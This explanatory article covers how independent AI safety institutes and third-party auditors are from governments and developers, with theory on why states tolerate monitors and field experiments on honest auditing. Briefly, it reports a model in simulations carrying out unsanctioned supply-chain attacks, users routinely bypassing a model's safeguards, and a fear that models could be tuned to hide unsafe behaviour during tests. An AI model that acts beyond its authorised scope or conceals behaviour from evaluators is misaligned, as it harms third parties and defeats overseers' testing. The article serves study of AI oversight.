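# Independence and state authority of AI safety institutes and third-party auditors

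## What these bodies are and what independence means

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test and study advanced AI models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments copied them within months. Private organisations do similar testing, and by 2026 governments were also asking for outside auditors to judge developers, the companies that train the models. The public cannot check these bodies' findings about risks, so whether to trust them depends a good deal on who can dismiss the people behind them, cut their funding or stop their reports.

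### Institutes, evaluators and auditors

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) identifies three features shared by the British, American and Japanese institutes. They are part of government, they employ technical specialists to work on the safety of advanced models, and they have no regulatory powers, so they cannot fine a developer or block a release. Most of their work involves evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Testers check, for example, whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, how well it acts on its own, and how easily users can get round its safeguards. The European Union's AI Office does some of this work too but, unlike these institutes, it also regulates the AI market.

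Private evaluators, of which METR and Apollo Research are the best known, measure models in much the same way but from outside the state. They are slightly older than the institutes. Araujo and colleagues date the start of the field to late 2022 and early 2023, when developers and a few non-profit research groups took it up. Private evaluators work at developers' invitation. The Associated Press noted in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that developers can limit an evaluator's access or choose not to use one.

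An auditor must judge whether a developer meets a stated standard, much as an accountant does with a company's books. An evaluator may report only a measurement, such as how many tasks a model completed. Under some proposals, the state would license auditors as "independent verification organisations". Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) describes an American draft bill that would require the largest developers to have a licensed auditor but would not require them to follow the auditor's recommendations. Evaluators can also be "embedded", meaning that they work inside a developer with standing access to its staff, models and records.

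Britain created a task force on advanced models in April 2023 and turned it into an institute that November, when the United States announced its own. Japan followed in February 2024, and by that autumn the EU, Singapore, Canada and France had comparable bodies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten countries besides Britain with such bodies. In 2025 the British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, though it has since changed its name again. In 2026 attention moved to outside auditors. Six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes audits by an external firm (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026).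 In October Scott Kupor, one of the officials in charge of federal AI policy, suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the power to verify compliance (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, 2026).

### One test from request to report

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a government gets access to an unreleased model. In May 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and got each of them to agree to let the task force test new models before release. In June he announced that the companies would give "early or priority access". The two sides had negotiated that wording but not the technical details.

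Officials first asked for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and a developer's most valuable property. Testers who have the weights can examine the inside of a model as well as talk to it. The companies refused because other governments would then ask for the weights too, and because they had already spent millions of dollars on security against theft. Officials dropped the request after realizing they could run their planned tests through a chat interface.

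Snooping remained a problem because the tests would run on the developers' own computers. Employees could watch the questions and, some researchers feared, adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the developers agreed to keep no logs of the institute's tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves, while the testers agreed not to type in classified information. To learn whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, they would ask about a harmless virus that requires the same skills.

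The institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini Ultra in this way before their release. In joint tests of one version of Claude, British and American testers found that it beat every other model they had tested on software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research, and that users could routinely bypass its safeguards. Neither institute had the power to hold the model back because of these findings.

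A clean result would not have certified the model as safe either. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of evaluation is too weak to rule out all risks, and that some of the experiments that would give more confidence can probably be done only inside the developers. The institute often does not publish its results or disclose whether a company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property.

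A more recent case shows what publishing an institute's findings can add to a developer's account. The Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of British government, confirmed that the AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, as LBC reported in *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, 3 September 2026, described Astra as better than its predecessor at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September, the institute published an evaluation which found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through the software it relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The two results come from different tests and could both be right. But for the first 25 days after release, outsiders relying on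 these two publications had only OpenAI's more favourable account.

### Independence from whom

Independence can mean two separate things. A body is independent of developers if the companies it examines cannot shape what it finds or reports, and independent of the state if ministers and officials cannot. When a body comes to serve those companies or the government instead of the public, this is usually called capture.

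A body can have either kind of independence without the other. No minister can dismiss the director of a private evaluator, but a developer can end the evaluator's work by declining to invite it back. The American institute is in roughly the opposite position. It is publicly funded and no developer appoints its head, but in April 2026 the White House removed a new director after four days, according to Transformer, and in June the administration stopped the institute from publishing its model assessments.

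Britain's AI Security Institute depends on both the government and AI developers. The government provides its money and staff posts, while the developers provide their models voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to compel them. Irving told TIME that in a purely voluntary regime, it is hard for the institute to avoid having to preserve its relationships with the companies. Several of its leaders have also worked for these companies, and the institute's own description of its leadership lists former team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their past employment is another tie to the developers, though hardly a fault of the institute, since few other places train people in the relevant skills.

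In practice the two dependences overlap. A government that wants investment from AI companies has a reason to discourage its own testers from criticizing them harshly, so a company can influence an institute without dealing with it. Critics told the Associated Press they feared something like this could happen in the United States, with officials softening findings in deference to the industry.

A government can also influence another country's institute through private companies. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) attributes the story to Politico, and neither company had confirmed it. If the report is right, the request restricted the British institute's work. The following month Britain's AI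 minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (2026), he adds that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be clear-eyed about how permanent such access is.

A second distinction, between formal and actual independence, applies in both directions. Formal independence is protection from interference under a statute, charter or contract, while actual independence is freedom from interference in practice. The Associated Press calls the American institute an independent division of the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Such a request could be made without changing the institute's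 formal status. A body with no legal protection can also operate freely for years because ministers like its work or are unaware of it.

Formal independence is fairly easy to check, since anyone can read the statute, but actual independence is much harder to observe. A body that never criticises the government may be under pressure, or it may have had nothing to criticise. Even a public warning proves little if the government welcomes it. The informative cases are those where a body finds something its government would prefer not to hear.

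### The five means of control

Governments have five main ways of limiting such a body. Developers can use some of the same ones, access above all.

The bluntest way for a government to influence an institute is to appoint and remove its head. A government that picks the head influences the institute's work before it begins, and one that can dismiss the head at will gives later heads a reason to avoid displeasing it. Appointments can also tie an institute to a government that isn't hostile to it. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. The dual role gives the institute a voice near the Prime Minister, but it also means that one of the institute's leaders advises the government it is supposed to inform impartially.

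A body's budget limits how many people it can hire and how many models it can examine. Britain's AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press estimates is about an eighth as much. A small budget can have the same effect as a punishment even if nobody intends it as one. Transformer reported that some members of Congress wanted to authorise far more for the American institute in 2026, but a procedural rule capped the figure at $20 million.

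Access covers models, staff, records and, for some tests, secret information. A government can help a tester get access by pressing developers or sharing intelligence, and it can also block access. The British institute lacked access to a new model in September 2026, even before the reported White House request. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 at its release, according to ITPro. A tester in that position keeps its budget, staff and right to publish, but it has no findings to publish.

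Governments can use control of publication to suppress reports or to release them. The American administration used it to stop reports from appearing. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records that in November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked the institute to publish a letter it had written to him about growing risks. The second use is more benign, but a government that chooses which warnings to release still has considerable influence over what the public believes, particularly if those warnings support its policy. Burnham was calling for an international agreement on AI safety at the time.

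A body's legal mandate is the list of things it may or must do. A minister can change that list by announcement unless it is set in statute, in which case the government has to go back to the legislature. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* (2025), Kyle renamed the British institute and said its scientists were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. The American change went further four months later. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) describes how the Commerce Secretary gave the American institute the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That is an advocate's job, which is hard to reconcile with testing American companies' products.

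A government can also move a body from one ministry to another, which can weaken the body by driving staff away, even if the new ministry is closer to power. In July 2026 Burnham abolished the department that housed the British institute and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* (2026) reports that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random.

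### What a government gains

Governments tolerate and pay for these bodies because they gain something from them, most basically technical knowledge. Before 2023 only the developers could run this kind of test, and they had a commercial reason to press ahead whatever the results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Getting this knowledge does not strictly require independence from the state. A minister can get accurate private advice from people he is free to dismiss, if they are willing to tell him unwelcome things.

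Early warning is a more demanding version of the same benefit, since the news is usually bad and the evidence incomplete. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which Burnham released, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, told him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they called themselves highly uncertain about this. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham quoted the conclusion to Parliament and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair.

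Independence matters most for gaining public trust. The British government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (DSIT, 2025) said that the institute would help to raise public confidence in AI and so speed up its use across the economy. This was an aim, not a measured result. A government can easily defeat it, because a body that ministers can silence will do little to reassure people who distrust ministers, and they most need reassuring. The aim is also awkward in itself, because an honest tester will sometimes have to lower confidence.

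The last gain is leverage over companies without the drawbacks of being a full regulator. Araujo and colleagues argue that being part of government probably helped the institutes negotiate access, since a company that refused a voluntary request would risk stricter enforcement later. They add that having no regulatory powers kept the institutes small, quick and out of some political fights. The leverage has limits, as the dispute over model weights showed. It also comes from closeness to the state, so more independence is not always better.

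The American institute had skilled staff but played only a minor part when the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. It seems to have tested the model days before the decision, but Transformer found little sign that the tests influenced the outcome. Some people therefore favor moving the institute closer to the White House, which they told the Associated Press might bring it prominence and perhaps funding. But an institute that close to the president may find it harder to publish anything he dislikes.

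## Theory: why governments tolerate monitors

Political scientists and economists have long asked why people in power put up with outsiders who watch and criticise them. They have mostly studied newspapers, charities and interest groups, but much of the reasoning also applies to AI institutes and auditors. In most of these theories, a government tolerates a monitor as long as the information or trust it gains is worth more than the embarrassment it risks. The theories differ on what the government gains and how it limits the risk.

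### Inspectors and alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, tried to explain why the US Congress seemed to neglect supervising federal agencies. They distinguished two ways of supervising. In a "police patrol", Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. With "fire alarms", Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to challenge an agency, such as rights to information and to a hearing, and acts when somebody complains.

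McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that members of Congress want credit from their supporters, have little time, and can correct an agency once they know about a problem. Patrols waste some of that time on conduct that nobody minds and, because they only take samples, miss some that voters do mind. Alarms alert members to cases that somebody cares about, and outsiders do most of the work of finding them. A member who answers an alarm also earns the gratitude of whoever raised it. McCubbins and Schwartz therefore predicted that Congress would rely mostly on alarms, and they thought its apparent neglect reflected a preference for the method that took less of its effort.

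AI safety institutes run patrols, since they choose models and test them. Private evaluators and whistleblowers are closer to alarms. The theory predicts that legislators will like having somebody else do the searching, which fits their growing interest in private auditors. But alarms work only if outsiders can notice the harm. People who lose a benefit know it, whereas ordinary users of a model can't tell whether it would help someone build a weapon. An AI alarm therefore depends on people with access to the developer, and the developer usually decides who gets it.

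Whether legislators can believe what they hear also matters. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a split between two groups of scholars. One group assumes that expert bureaucrats will mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision amounts to giving it up. The other assumes that oversight solves the problem. Which group is right depends on how much legislators can learn from their informants. An evaluator who would lose access by complaining may stay silent, and a rival developer may complain too readily.

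### A ruler who needs the news

Unlike Congress, a dictator risks losing power if he lets people raise alarms. *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2009) assumes that a dictator can't see for himself whether his bureaucrats work well. Free media let him reward the good ones and punish the bad ones, which improves his government, but the same news also reaches citizens, who may revolt. A ruler with plenty of oil depends less on competent officials, so he has less reason to take that risk. Using data on many countries over time, Egorov, Guriev and Sonin found that media were less free in oil-rich economies, especially in non-democracies, even after they controlled for fixed differences between countries.

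That model treats media freedom as all or nothing. Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, asked why a regime might allow some investigative reporting and stop the rest. An earlier draft, Lorentzen (2009), in *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship*, sets out a full model, which runs as follows:

1. The central government sets a limit on how much bad news the press may print, and a punishment for any official whose district appears in a bad report.
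2. Officials decide whether to take bribes.
3. Each community learns whether it is doing badly. This depends partly on its official's honesty and partly on a nationwide condition, such as the state of the economy, that nobody observes directly.
4. Journalists report on discontented communities until they reach the limit, and then censors stop them.
5. Communities see the total number of reports and decide whether to revolt. The more of them join, the likelier they are to win.

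A freer press lets a government deter corruption with milder punishments. Let *g* be what an official gains from a bribe, *b* the proportion by which honesty cuts a community's chance of doing badly, and *e* the chance that the press exposes a corrupt official. Honest officials face exposure too, with probability (1 − *b*)*e*, because bad times can hit a well-run district. Corruption therefore raises the chance of exposure by *be*, and the smallest punishment that deters it is *g*/(*be*). If *g* is 10, *b* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.4, the punishment must be 50. Censorship that halves the chance of exposure doubles the required punishment to 100. Lorentzen assumes that the burden of punishing officials rises faster than the severity of the punishment. Frequent mild punishments then burden the government less than rare harsh ones, so a freer press makes its officials easier to control.

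A free press is also dangerous to the government because it shows each discontented community exactly how many others share its grievance. When censors cut reporting off at a limit, people know only that discontent is at least that high. If the limit is low enough, this uncertainty keeps them from rebelling. The government's best partial policy, which Lorentzen calls loose censorship, sets the limit as high as it can go without the censorship itself provoking a revolt. Officials then stay honest and nobody rebels. The policy becomes more attractive when corruption is damaging and the government has few other ways of catching it. It works only if journalists keep to local failures, because free reporting on national politics would reveal how widespread discontent is.

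Some evidence from China fits this account. Lorentzen cites an instruction to journalists to "swat flies but don't beat tigers", meaning they may expose minor officials but not powerful ones. He also describes how the Central Propaganda Department let reporters investigate the schools that collapsed in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, then made them stop. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, collected millions of social media posts from nearly 1,400 services before censors could remove them. In a draft quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Using Internet Censorship to Infer What the Chinese Government Worries About* (2012), they concluded that the censorship was not meant to suppress criticism of the state or the Party. Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, examined 1,403 secret directives and found that over the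 years the authorities banned fewer reports but gave more instructions on how to write them.

None of this proves that the Chinese government reasons as the model assumes. Censors might instead just concentrate on the most sensitive topics. Lorentzen acknowledges this possibility but argues that it doesn't explain why the authorities open a subject for a while and then close it. His argument is somewhat persuasive, though a slow or divided administration might produce the same pattern.

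If the model applies to AI, a government will let a monitor report on particular developers or local agencies but will restrict general judgements about whether its own AI policy is working. It will also restrict publication most when the public is already anxious, which may be when warnings matter most. In an extension of the model, Lorentzen shows that a regime may reduce media freedom when people get more information through channels it can't control, such as the internet. By analogy, leaks and reports from foreign institutes could lead a government to tighten control over its own institute. These effects should be weaker in a democracy, where ministers fear losing an election rather than being overthrown, and where courts and legislatures can resist them.

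Two related models add reasons to leave a monitor some freedom. In *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2022), a government limits its censorship because it relies on the same information as its citizens. *Segment and Rule* (Heo and Zerbini, 2026) finds that a regime can win more compliance if citizens can get round its censorship with modest effort than if it blocks everything. Its supporters read only state propaganda, while its opponents make that effort to read independent reports and comply when those reports are favourable. This means that an AI institute's favourable findings are worth more if it is free to criticise, because they can then persuade people who don't trust ministers.

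### Useful groups that avoid politics

The rulers in these models deliberately choose how much to tolerate. Spires (2011), in *Contingent Symbiosis and Civil Society in an Authoritarian State*, describes a less orderly kind of tolerance. Chinese law requires every non-governmental organisation to find a government agency to supervise it. Many grassroots groups have no such sponsor and are formally illegal, yet they operate openly. Spires studied how they survive through fieldwork among the groups and the officials who deal with them.

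His explanation starts with officials' careers. Local officials answer to superiors who expect economic growth and social stability, so they need achievements to report. They often lack the means to deal with problems such as HIV or the schooling of migrant workers' children. They give up little by letting a group help with these problems, and they can claim the credit. One activist won over a reluctant local authority by saying that his programme would support 400 people, a number that officials could put in their reports. Another group cancelled a training course because provincial officials objected. The officials were pleased at the deference and said that next time the group need only tell them in advance.

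Groups can easily lose this tolerance. Some village officials welcomed a group of student volunteers who taught in poor schools and boasted about them to their superiors. Others turned the group away, and its leaders suspected these officials feared that outsiders would notice bad teaching or missing money. Activists told Spires that a group could do anything as long as it didn't get too big. Censorship also helps small groups, because higher officials hear little about them from the press and local officials have reasons not to mention them. Spires calls the relationship "contingent symbiosis" because both sides benefit but the government can end it at any time. Hildebrandt, who compared Chinese organisations working on the environment, HIV/AIDS and gay and lesbian rights, also found that governments and these groups depend on each other, and he argues that the arrangement strengthens the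 state.

On this account, an AI monitor lasts longest if it solves problems that officials already want solved, lets them take the credit and doesn't question their policy. Even then, having been tolerated in the past doesn't protect it if the government changes its mind. *Will There Be a Civil Society in the Xi Jinping Era?* (2021) reports that some scholars of Chinese civil society have more recently described the most stringent crackdown since 1989, while others stress that voluntary groups there have always had to negotiate with the state.

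### Tying the government's own hands

In Lorentzen's model, the power to censor can hurt the government that holds it. If people already believe that discontent is widespread, they will revolt under a total news blackout because they hear nothing that would change their minds. Honest reporting would calm them in good years, so the government would gain from a free press. But it can't credibly promise one, because people know that once they trusted the reports, it could prevent any revolt by cutting the bad ones. The government therefore ends up with a blackout and a higher risk of revolt than it would face with a free press.

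Economists call this a time-inconsistency problem, meaning that a government will later want to break the promise that is best to make today. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government free to choose the best policy at every moment can do worse than one bound by a rule. In the paper's best-known application, a government promises low inflation and workers accept modest wages. The government can then raise employment by letting prices rise. Workers expect this and ask for higher wages from the start, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposed handing monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does.

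A government might make a similar promise to tell the public when its testers find a dangerous model. If the finding arrives just before an election or a large investment, ministers will want to delay publishing it. People who expect this won't be much reassured when ministers report no danger. The promise is easier to believe if someone whom ministers can't dismiss or overrule decides whether to publish.

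The argument assumes that the government values being believed and that it would lose more by taking the power back than by keeping its word. The second assumption is more likely to hold for freedoms written into a statute than for those a minister granted by announcement. The theory predicts that governments will grant formal independence when they need to convince a sceptical public, and will see little reason to grant it when they only want advice.

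### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how these reasons interact. Suppose that in a given year a monitor has a 0.3 chance of a finding about developers that is worth 100 to the government. It also has a 0.1 chance of a finding about the government itself, such as a failure in its own use of AI, that would harm the government by 200. If the government tolerates the monitor and lets it publish freely, its expected gain is 0.3 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 10.

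The government could instead screen what the monitor publishes and hold back anything embarrassing. This removes the expected cost of 20, but readers who know about the screening trust the remaining reports less. If they discount them by a share *d*, the government keeps 30(1 − *d*). Screening beats toleration when this is more than 10, so the government gains by leaving the monitor alone only if readers discount the screened reports by more than two thirds.

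Now suppose an embarrassing finding would cost 400.

| Government's choice | Expected value if embarrassment costs 200 | Expected value if it costs 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate free publication | 10 | −10 |
| Screen publication | 30(1 − *d*) | 30(1 − *d*) |
| Abolish the monitor | 0 | 0 |

At this cost, the government would rather have no monitor than tolerate one, but it would rather screen the monitor's reports than abolish it, unless readers ignore the reports completely. A law that bans screening would therefore protect the reports in the 200 case but give the government a reason to close the monitor in the 400 case. Supporters of independence would also need to deter the government from abolishing the monitor, or a stronger guarantee of publication could leave them without one.

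The example also assumes that the whole value of a finding depends on public trust. Suppose instead that half of it comes from what ministers learn in private, which public distrust doesn't reduce. Screening is then worth 15 + 15(1 − *d*), which is at least 15 however suspicious the public becomes, and so always more than the 10 from toleration. A government that mainly wants to be informed has no selfish reason to allow free publication.

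### Licensing private regulators

A government can also pass the work to private firms. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, assume that governments lack the specialist knowledge to write good detailed rules for AI, and that companies left to regulate themselves don't answer to the public. They propose that governments decide what results they want, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed. American bills to license private verifiers resemble this plan.

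Competition could also lead to lax regulation, since a developer choosing its own regulator has an obvious reason to pick a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark rely on licensing to prevent this. The state no longer appoints a regulator's head or pays its staff, but it keeps a powerful means of control because a regulator cannot operate without a licence. A government could use that power against a regulator that is too lenient or one that is too critical of the government.

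*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses evolutionary game theory to study what would keep such regulators careful. In its model, developers and regulators tend to copy whichever behaviour has been earning more. The paper compares two ways for a government to reward regulators. A "bounty" pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant" incentive pays all regulators except those found to have missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

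The difference is clearest in a simplified version where the reward is *g* and the extra cost of careful inspection is *c*, with *g* larger than *c*. The version assumes that careful regulators catch every unsafe developer, careless ones catch none, and the government discovers every miss.

| Regulator and developer | Payoff under a bounty | Payoff under a vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Careful regulator, safe developer | −*c* | *g* − *c* |
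| Careful regulator, unsafe developer | *g* − *c* | *g* − *c* |
| Careless regulator, safe developer | 0 | *g* |
| Careless regulator, unsafe developer | 0 | 0 |

Developers will probably learn to behave safely under careful regulators and cut corners under careless ones. Under a bounty, careful regulators then find nothing and lose *c*, while careless ones lose nothing, so more regulators become careless. The vigilant incentive gives careful regulators *g* − *c* and careless ones nothing, so more become careful. Bova and colleagues recommend the vigilant incentive and warn that governments could easily choose the bounty by mistake.

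The table shows a weakness in their solution. If all developers behave safely whoever inspects them, a careless regulator earns *g* and a careful one only *g* − *c*, so standards can slip until some developer takes advantage. The government must also find out about the misses, which it could do through its own tests, whistleblowers or an accident, but for the gravest risks an accident is too late. A government that has left testing to the market because it lacks expertise may struggle to tell which regulators deserve their reward.

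The model also barely addresses independence from the state. It assumes that the government wants unsafe developers caught and will pay the regulator's reward as promised. But a regulator whose findings embarrassed the government would still depend on it for that reward.

### Governments that do not act as one

Most of these theories treat a government as one person who weighs costs and benefits. Lorentzen states this assumption openly, but Spires found that groups in China often survived because the government did not act as one. An environmental group in the southwest studied people displaced by a large dam and sent its report to Beijing. The central government then made the province provide another $9 million to resettle the displaced people. When provincial officials resisted the group, its leader asked colleagues in the capital to speak to friends in central ministries.

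Divisions within a government can also destroy a monitor. In the first version of the illustrative example, the government gains 10 overall by tolerating the monitor. Suppose the ministry in charge of it receives only a third of the benefit but takes all the blame. The ministry's net gain is 10 − 20 = −10, so it would close a monitor that the rest of the government should want to keep. Predicting what will happen to an AI institute therefore requires knowing which office can dismiss its head or stop its reports, and what that office stands to lose. The American institute belonged to the Commerce Department, but the White House removed its director in April 2026.

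Governments may also not know their own interests well enough to make this calculation. When Britain and the United States set up their institutes in 2023, nobody could have reliably estimated how often the institutes would embarrass ministers or how much that would hurt the government. A government may tolerate a monitor because it underestimates the risk, then change its mind after one bad experience. In the example, if ministers raise their estimate of the chance of an embarrassing finding from 0.1 to 0.2, the value of toleration falls from 10 to −10, even though the monitor has not changed its behaviour. A government's tolerance of a monitor before any damaging finding is therefore weak evidence of how it will react to the first one.

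## Field experiments on monitors and auditors

Theories like these depend on assumptions about how auditors and officials respond to incentives, and two large field experiments have tested some of these assumptions. In one, researchers changed how auditors of Indian factories were hired and paid. In the other, a different team worked with a private group that rated Chinese cities on whether they published pollution data. Neither involved AI, but both bear on how to keep an outside monitor honest and when a government will tolerate one.

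### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The scheme had formal safeguards. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

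These safeguards did not work well. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write that the regulators, auditors and plants they spoke to all considered the reports unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some measurements. The board thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits scrapped, on the grounds that the board was ignoring them.

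With the board's cooperation, the researchers took all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, which differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, instead of a payment from the plant.
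3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat measurements at some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of readings for airborne particles as over the legal limit, whereas the colleges found 59%. In the auditors' reports, 73% of readings were just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% in the colleges' measurements. The auditors seem to have invented figures low enough to pass but not low enough to look odd. Across all pollutants, they falsely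 reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. Some auditors still cheated under the new system, since 39% of its particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements. The improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them.

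About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many stayed over the limit. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board punished plants. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases when its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was only slightly over.

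The emissions result is less secure than the honesty result. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations, so the readings are probably genuine.

The experiment also can't show which of the four changes mattered, because the researchers introduced them together. They had too few plants to test each one separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor could take a higher fee without doing more work. Repeat measurements would be a weak threat if plants could keep hiring lenient auditors, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. When the accuracy payments began, reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26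 standard deviations relative to the old one, which is some evidence that the payments helped. But all the auditors in the new system started getting them at the same time, so something else may have caused the jump.

The researchers tested central payment together with random assignment and regular checks on the auditors, so the study gives much weaker support to a law that only pays AI auditors from a central fund than to one that adopts all three measures. They also followed the plants for just two years, and they warn that the people repeating the measurements might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

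### Rating Chinese cities

China's national rules require city governments to publish information about pollution, including which companies have broken the law and how officials handled complaints. Many cities publish much less than the rules require. Since 2008 the Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, a private group, has scored cities from 0 to 100 on how well they comply. A city that met every requirement would score 60, and it could earn the other 40 points by making the information prompt, complete and easy to use.

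Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues worked with the group to score 50 cities that it had not rated before (*Non‐Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates*, 2019). They published the scores of 25 randomly chosen cities in the group's annual report and on social media, and sent them to those cities' environmental bureaus. They kept the other 25 scores secret. The scorers didn't know which cities had been chosen for publication.

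| Average score | Published cities | Secret cities | Extra gain in published cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 39.9 | 39.8 | – |
| First year | 48.8 | 41.5 | 7.3 |
| Second year | 53.4 | 46.3 | 6.9 |

Scores rose in both groups, probably because the central government was tightening its demands, but they rose about 7 points more where the researchers published them. The first-year difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The second-year difference is a little less certain, because a gap that large would appear about 6% of the time if publication had no effect. Even the cities with published scores remained below the 60 points that full compliance would have earned.

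The researchers deliberately picked cities that they expected to respond well, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. But publishing one city's score seems to have put pressure on other cities in the same province, which improved almost as much as if their own scores had been published. That would make the gap in the table too small, although this part of the analysis covers only 23 cities. The scores measure only what cities disclosed, not how much they polluted.

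### Why the central government allowed it

Anderson and colleagues explain the result with a model of a central government that can't easily see what a city is doing. Let *c* be the cost of checking on the city, *δ* the harm to the central government when the city breaks the rules (mainly through public discontent), and *e* the share of that harm it can undo by catching the city. If the city breaks the rules with probability *p*, a check recovers *peδ* on average. When this is more than *c*, the central government always checks, so the city complies. When it is less, the central government never checks, so the city stops complying. The model is stable only when the two are equal, at *p* = *c*/(*eδ*).

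For example, if *c* is 20, *e* is 0.5 and *δ* is 100, the city breaks the rules 40% of the time. A private group that does half of the checking work for free reduces *c* to 10 and violations to 20%. The group could achieve the same reduction by doubling public anger about violations, but an authoritarian government fears that anger, so it has a reason to allow groups that make checking cheaper and to stop those that mobilise people, much as in Lorentzen's account of the Chinese press.

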